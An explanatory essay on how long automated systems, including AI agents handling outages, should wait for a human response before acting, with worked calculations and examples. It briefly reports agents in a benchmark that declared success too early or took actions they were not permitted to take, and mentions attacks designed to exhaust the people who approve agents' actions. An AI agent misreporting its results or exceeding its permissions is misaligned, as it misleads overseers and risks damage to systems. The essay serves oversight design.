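When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decisions back to a person, or ends the session if nobody is connected. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is sensible only if they get few enough requests to read each one.

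### AI agents as first responders to outages

When a website fails at night, monitoring software usually alerts an on-call engineer. Boris Tane, who has founded a company to change this, wants an AI agent to respond first and escalate to an engineer only when needed. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, quotes his proposal that software should fix what it can and call a person only for "something genuinely novel, with the evidence already assembled".

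Speed is the best argument for letting agents act without waiting for approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that agents resolved well-understood network incidents about 100 times faster than people did. A repair that takes a person an hour would therefore take an agent 36 seconds. If the agent first waited five minutes for approval, the repair would take less than six minutes in total, but about nine times as long as it would without the wait.

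Agents have more trouble with less familiar failures. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested agents on 20 realistic outage tasks, and GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 65%. Some repairs did not last, and some agents declared success too early or took actions they weren't permitted to take. An agent that wrongly treats a problem as fixed won't call anyone, so the timer that alerts an engineer should run outside the agent and stop only when independent measurements have stayed normal for a while.

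Hochstein, an engineer who writes about reliability, expects agents to fix many outages but worries about those they make worse. In his scenario, a person joins only after the agent has tried several repairs and failed. That person has to understand the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes. Hochstein is making a prediction and describes no actual incident of this kind, but pilots were in a similar position when MCAS, the automated flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, kept moving the stabiliser.

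A deadline would reduce this risk. For example, after ten minutes or two failed repairs, the software could take away the agent's permission to make changes and alert an engineer. For a severe outage, it should alert the engineer at the start and let the agent work in the meantime. This will wake engineers for some problems that the agent would have solved, but an outage such as the loss of a shop's checkout can justify that.

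Even an engineer who joins in time may be out of practice. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies researcher Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation takes over the routine work through which people learn and leaves them the unusual cases that need the most skill. Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall while complex incidents take longer to resolve.

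A company that tracks only its average resolution time could miss that its engineers are getting slower at hard incidents. In an invented example, a team of five engineers handles 90 routine incidents a year that take 60 minutes each and 10 hard ones that take 120, an average of 66 minutes. Agents then start resolving the routine ones in 1 minute each, so each engineer handles 2 incidents a year instead of 20. If the lost practice doubles the time engineers need for a hard incident to 240 minutes, the overall average still falls to 25 minutes.

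Kalache recommends that engineers regularly practise on simulated outages, as airline pilots practise for engine failures. He works for Rootly, an incident-software company that has helped to develop such a simulator. He gives no data on whether engineers have become slower. Regular practice is still a reasonable remedy, and a team can easily try it by letting engineers handle some routine daytime incidents without the agent.

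Engineers lose experience when agents handle incidents for them, and the agents don't automatically gain it. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) argues that human operators improve by reusing what they learned from past incidents, whereas current agents start each one from scratch. A company that hands its routine incidents to agents without keeping good records could end up with no engineer who remembers the last similar failure and no agent with a record of it.

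### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article specifically mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which routine approval exposes. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

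The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only helps a programmer write code usually falls outside both groups.

Article 14 doesn't specify how long a system must wait for a person, how fast the person must answer, what the system should do if nobody answers, or how quickly the stop button must work. Providers of high-risk systems will have to choose these rules and time limits themselves, and show that a person can exercise real control within them. For comparison, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

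## Setting the window: what the cases have in common and a worked calculation

A five-minute window would be far too long for a defibrillator, but a manager who approves payments once a day would need much longer. The table compares the nine cases. For systems that only call people, the last column gives the consequences of calling them unnecessarily.

| Case | Time available | Response window | Next in the chain | Default on silence | Cost of a wrong activation |
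|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's watch alarm | Minutes to hours | 3.5 to 12.5 min until the captain hears it | Captain, then other crew | Keeps sounding | Lost sleep |
| Chemical plant (pressure example) | 40 min | 10 min | Nobody | Turns off the heating | Lost production |
| Hospital monitor | About a minute to hours | Usually no limit | A second nurse, in some hospitals | Keeps sounding | A wasted trip |
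| Wearable defibrillator | A few minutes | About 30 s of alarms | Nobody | Gives a shock | Pain, rarely a dangerous rhythm |
| Aircraft (Autoland) | Minutes to hours | 2 min to cancel | Air traffic controllers | Lands | Conflict with other traffic |
| Level 3 car | Seconds to minutes | At least 10 s | Nobody | Stops | A stationary car in traffic |
| Driverless taxi awaiting advice | Very little if it blocks an ambulance | No useful limit | Roadside staff | Stays where it is | A collision, if it drives on wrongly |
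| School gun detection | Often under 5 min | No set limit; the review took about 2 min | Fifteen people at once | No police, on paper | Armed police confront students |
| AI agent | Minutes for an outage, days for a payment | Often 5 min | Another reviewer or a manager | Usually refuses | Lost money or data |

The length of the window often depends little on the time available. A ship's alarm has the same range of settings in mid-ocean as near a coast, and several makers of AI agents use a five-minute window even for actions that could wait until morning.

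### What to check before copying a window

A plant that can shut down can use a short window, because a mistaken shutdown usually only interrupts production. A hospital monitor can't put the patient into a safe state, so shortening its window helps only if someone else then reaches the patient sooner.

If an action is easy to undo, the system can take it early and keep asking, as Garmin's does when it descends before landing. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software that lacked such a step. Each member of a research group had an assistant program, called Friday, that asked whether its user would attend a meeting. After five minutes without a reply, it acted on its own, and one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Postponing it by 15 minutes would have left time for an answer with little disruption. Small steps also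 need a limit, because another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Silence is evidence of a problem only if the problem could keep the person from answering. Fibrillation can, because it makes the patient collapse, but a wrong payment doesn't stop the reviewer from answering. Silence can also mean that the person is declining. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. If the user ignored the offer, LookOut withdrew it after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want the service.

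A window that works for single alerts can fail when many arrive together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models software that either handles each new case automatically or passes it to a person, depending on the case's risk, the algorithm's current reliability and the number of cases already waiting. A fixed rule such as "escalate everything above 5% risk" does not account for the number of cases waiting.

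When several agents share one person, the order in which that person answers their questions also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that scoring each question separately does not give the best order. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The simulation gave the software the probability that its own searches for the answer would succeed, which a real system would have to estimate.

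Escalating more actions can also make a system less safe, because it causes alert fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts software that escalates five actions a day with software that escalates 500, and argues that safety is highest when the software escalates only some of the risky actions.

### When to act on silence

Suppose the window has ended and nobody has answered. Let q be the probability that the alert is real, given the silence. H is the harm that acting now would prevent if the alert is real, and C is the harm that acting would cause if it is not. On average, acting prevents q × H and causes (1 − q) × C, so the system should act when

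q × H > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently q > C ÷ (H + C).

If H is 20 times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%.

| H compared with C | Act if q is above |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

The rule also gives the minimum H that would justify a call. About 3% of the emergency calls about unresponsive robotaxi passengers in Austin ended in hospital, so calling is worthwhile if a needed call prevents more than 32 times as much harm as a wasted call causes.

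Medical researchers use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) notes that doctors have not used the formula widely, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly different from those they apply in practice. Double counting may be one reason for the difference. If a designer defines a "real" alert as one that would have led to an injury, q already includes the chance of injury, and including it in H as well would count it twice.

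Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use expected values to make an earlier decision about whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The designer needs to know how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the benefit or harm of right and wrong decisions, and how often failures occur.

Suppose a machine misses 1% of failures and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other checks, while a person misses 20% and gives a false alarm on 1%. Suppose also that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 2% of checks involve a failure, the machine's errors do as much harm as 5.3 false alarms per 100 checks, and the person's do as much as 9.0. If 0.5% of checks involve a failure, the figures are 5.1 and 3.0. The person becomes the better choice when fewer than about 1% of checks involve a failure, because the machine's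 extra false alarms then do more harm than the person's extra misses.

This comparison gives the whole job to either the person or the machine, whereas a timeout lets the person try first and has the machine act if they don't respond. The inputs to Sheridan and Parasuraman's method do not include response time, so a designer who uses it for urgent alerts should count a late response as a miss.

C largely determines whether to warn a person or act for them. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) considers a driver who has not braked for a slowing car ahead. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer recognises the danger, notices that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds. If the probabilities of these steps are 95%, 99% and 80%, a warning prevents 75% of crashes. Automatic braking does not need the driver's response, so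 it prevents 94%. Both designs react to a safe road equally often, but a needless warning is annoying, while needless braking may cause a rear-end crash.

### How long to wait

The system should wait another minute as long as

r × G > D,

where r is the chance that somebody answers in that minute, G is how much better a human answer would be than acting automatically, and D is the expected harm from the delay. If an answer would save $20,000 and a minute's delay adds $100 of expected damage, waiting is worthwhile while the chance of an answer in the next minute is above 0.5%.

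Scerri and colleagues derive a similar condition. It implies that if the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer never changes, a system that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. A timeout therefore needs a reason, such as a deadline, accelerating harm, or a falling chance of an answer. For example, an engineer who has slept through ten minutes of ringing will probably sleep through another minute.

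The right window also depends on how the alert reaches people. The Friday users took an average of five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, a five-minute timeout would expire unanswered 37% of the time at the workstation and 92% of the time on the handheld.

Sometimes the system should act, or do nothing, without asking anyone. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. Horvitz uses the same structure for software that can do nothing, ask the user or act.

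For example, let C be 1 and H be 20, and suppose the person always answers correctly. Asking adds a loss of 0.05 for the interruption, plus 2 for the delay if the alert is real. The system should then ask if the probability that the alert is real is between about 0.3% and 32%. It should do nothing below that range and act immediately above it.

Delay does less harm if the system can use the time. In Wang and colleagues' model, agents continue with work that does not depend on the answer, so an agent with plenty of such work can be better off asking early. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it.

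### When nobody in the chain answers

Suppose two people each answer in time with probability 0.8. If their failures are independent, both fail to answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a network fault, silences both of them 5% of the time, and that the 0.8 applies the rest of the time. The chance of silence is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.8%.

| People in the chain | Silence if independent | Silence with the shared cause |
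|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding more people cannot reduce the risk that nobody responds below 5%, because the shared cause would stop all of them from responding. Cutting the probability of the shared cause from 5% to 1% would lower the risk for a two-person chain to 5.0%, which is better than adding a third person. Designers could do this by alerting the backup through a different phone network or supplier.

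If 0.8 is each person's overall response rate, including the times when the shared cause keeps them from responding, the chance that neither of two people responds is 7.4% instead of 8.8%. This is the right calculation when the rate comes from past records.

Failures often share a cause. On *NCL Salten*, one switched-off alarm silenced the entire chain. Alerting vendors can fail in the same way. PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) reports that a fault in the company's message queues disrupted outgoing notifications and may have caused it to reject some customers' incoming alerts. Rootly's *Delayed Paging* (2025) reports that a supplier's fault delayed alerts to on-call staff. Rootly was still warning of late alerts 1 hour and 46 minutes after its first notice.

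People may also try less hard if they know somebody else is checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who had a partner. In experiments of this kind, participants who believed a crewmate was also monitoring checked significantly less often and missed more unexpected failures. The effect was smaller when they expected feedback on their individual performance. If knowing about the backup lowered both people's rates from 0.8 to 0.7, neither person in the two-person chain would respond 13.6% of the time.

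### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the cooling in a small company's server room fails at night. All the figures in this example are invented. The temperature rises from 22°C by 0.5°C a minute, and the heat will ruin the servers at 42°C, 40 minutes after the failure. A sensor raises an alert at 26°C, 8 minutes after the failure. An engineer can solve the problem from home by starting a spare cooling unit. Otherwise, software can shut down the servers, which takes 5 minutes and leaves the company's website offline until morning.

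The designer works backwards from minute 40. The shutdown needs 5 minutes, and the designer keeps another 3 in reserve in case the room heats faster than expected. The shutdown must therefore begin by minute 32, which leaves 24 minutes after the alert for people to respond.

In earlier tests at night, half of the engineers started the spare unit within 5 minutes, 80% within 9 minutes and 82% within 21 minutes. The other 18% slept through the alert. A window based on the median would be too short for half of the engineers. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) also stress the importance of variation in response times. Their model of drivers predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

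The designer chooses the 80th percentile, 9 minutes, and adds a 3-minute buffer so that an engineer who sees the unit has not started can try again. Each person then needs a 12-minute window, and two fit into the 24 minutes. Giving the first engineer all 24 minutes would raise their chance of success only from 80% to 82%, so calling a backup is a much better use of the time.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
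| 0 | The cooling fails |
| 8 | The system alerts the first engineer |
| 20 | Latest time to alert the backup |
| 32 | The automatic shutdown begins if nobody has responded |
| 37 | The shutdown is complete |
| 40 | The servers would have been ruined |

With the same 5% shared cause as before, nobody responds to 8.8% of alerts. Whether the software should then shut down the servers depends on q. Suppose 10% of alerts are real and the others come from a faulty sensor. The engineers' silence is not evidence about the temperature, so silence alone leaves q at 10%. But 80% of the false alerts clear by themselves within 24 minutes. Out of 1,000 alerts, 100 real and 180 false ones remain after that time, so q = 100 ÷ 280, or 36%.

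If the cooling has failed, a shutdown prevents a net loss of $400,000 (H). A needless shutdown costs $20,000 in lost sales (C). H is 20 times C, which puts the threshold at 4.8%, and q is far above that. On average, shutting down prevents about $143,000 of harm and causes about $13,000, so the software should go ahead with the shutdown.

The software should not wait beyond minute 32 either. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an engineer answers in the next minute and saves the $20,000, so waiting that minute saves $200 on average. If that minute also adds one percentage point to the chance of ruining the servers in a real failure, it costs an average of 0.36 × 0.01 × $400,000, or about $1,400. At minute 25, another minute adds almost no risk, so the software should still wait.

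If the company adds servers and the room heats by 0.8°C a minute instead of 0.5, the alert comes at minute 5, the servers would fail at minute 25, and the shutdown has to begin by minute 17. That leaves people 12 minutes to respond, enough for only one window. With no time left to alert the backup, the chance that nobody responds rises from 8.8% to 24%. Alerting both engineers at once keeps it at 8.8%, but each false alert then wakes two people.

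The faster heating changes whom the system should call and when, but the default if nobody answers stays the same. Fewer false alerts will clear within 12 minutes, so q will be lower than 36%, but it cannot fall below the original 10%.

### Testing the window with drills

The company can check its figures with unannounced drills. It might warm the sensor at 3 am, with the shutdown command disconnected, and record when the spare cooling unit starts, not when someone acknowledges the alert. The company should test the shutdown separately, at a time when the website can be offline.

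A few drills give only a rough estimate of how often engineers respond in time. If they do so in 16 out of 20 drills, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to 94%. At 56%, two people responding independently would both miss 19% of alerts, compared with 4% at the observed 80%. Even 40 successes in 50 drills give an interval of about 66% to 90%.

Shared causes are harder to find this way. If a shared cause stops everybody from responding 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't show up in any of 20 drills. The company should test likely causes directly, for example by switching off the office network and checking whether anybody's phone still rings.

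For approval requests, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting artificial failures and known bad outputs to measure how many the reviewers catch. It also proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests recording how often people approve an action without opening the available evidence. Inserted failures and approval records can both reveal reviewers who respond on time without reading the requests.

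Drills add alerts, but they don't necessarily add to alert fatigue, because they also raise the share of alerts that require a response. If a team gets 30 alerts a year and 3 are real, adding 10 drills raises that share from 10% (3 of 30) to 33% (13 of 40).

### When q and H are unknown

Designers often have only a rough idea of q and H, especially for events that have never happened. They can still calculate how wrong their estimates would have to be to change the decision. In the original server-room example, an automatic shutdown is right unless fewer than 1% of alerts are real or a needless shutdown costs more than about $222,000. The company can rule out both without precise figures. If a plausible error would change the decision, a cheaper or more reversible action is usually a better default.

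Estimates of q also become outdated, but requiring recent evidence can rule out most automation. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tests a system that may decide cases without review only while recent audits support it. On one dataset, with 10% of cases audited, the system was allowed to do so 25.4% of the time if audit results arrived immediately, but only 2.9% if they arrived seven periods late.

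An attacker can also make silence misleading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks designed to tire out the people who approve an agent's actions. A q measured on ordinary nights would not apply during such an attack, so a sudden burst of requests should suspend any default that allows risky actions when nobody responds.

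### When the harms fall on different people

Adding H and C treats harms as interchangeable regardless of who bears them. A defibrillator patient who suffers the pain of a mistaken shock also benefits from a needed one, but at Kenwood High School four students suffered the consequences of a false alert in a system meant to protect everyone.

Djulbegovic and colleagues weight their formula by how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A designer can add a similar weight for people who are harmed by mistakes but don't get the benefit. If H is 20 times C, counting the harm to these people five times as much raises the threshold from 4.8% to 5 ÷ 25, or 20%.

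The formula cannot determine the right weight. A company that does not bear C, such as a robotaxi company that does not pay for ambulances, has an incentive to choose a low one. The people who bear C, or a regulator on their behalf, should help choose the weight.

### When a person has to decide

Some people object that a machine should not make certain decisions, even when the calculation favours automatic action. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki and Sheridan quote, requires drivers to have their vehicle under control "in all circumstances". If a person must always be in control, automatic braking is not allowed. Inagaki and Sheridan nevertheless conclude that it is indispensable when a driver fails to act.

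They also describe simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake. Drivers were less willing to accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. People may mind automation less when it does something they failed to do than when it stops them from doing something they want. Inagaki and Sheridan's compromise for lane changes is to make the steering wheel harder to turn, but not so hard that a determined driver can't turn it.

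Requiring a human decision also does not ensure that a person is available to make one. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) points out that human oversight depends on system design, training and staffing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) accepts more automation when there is too little time for a competent review, and calls for a record of who granted the system that authority. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), each approval request has a deadline and a default that a policy defines beforehand. A named person can therefore be responsible for the default even if nobody answers an alert.

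This does not fully answer the objection, because a person who approves a default in advance has not judged the particular case. When EU law requires two people to confirm a face match, a missing response has to count as a refusal. Likewise, a system should not send armed police after a camera alert that nobody has reviewed. The designer can still add reviewers, call the backup sooner or let the system take a milder step automatically, such as locking the school's outside doors.
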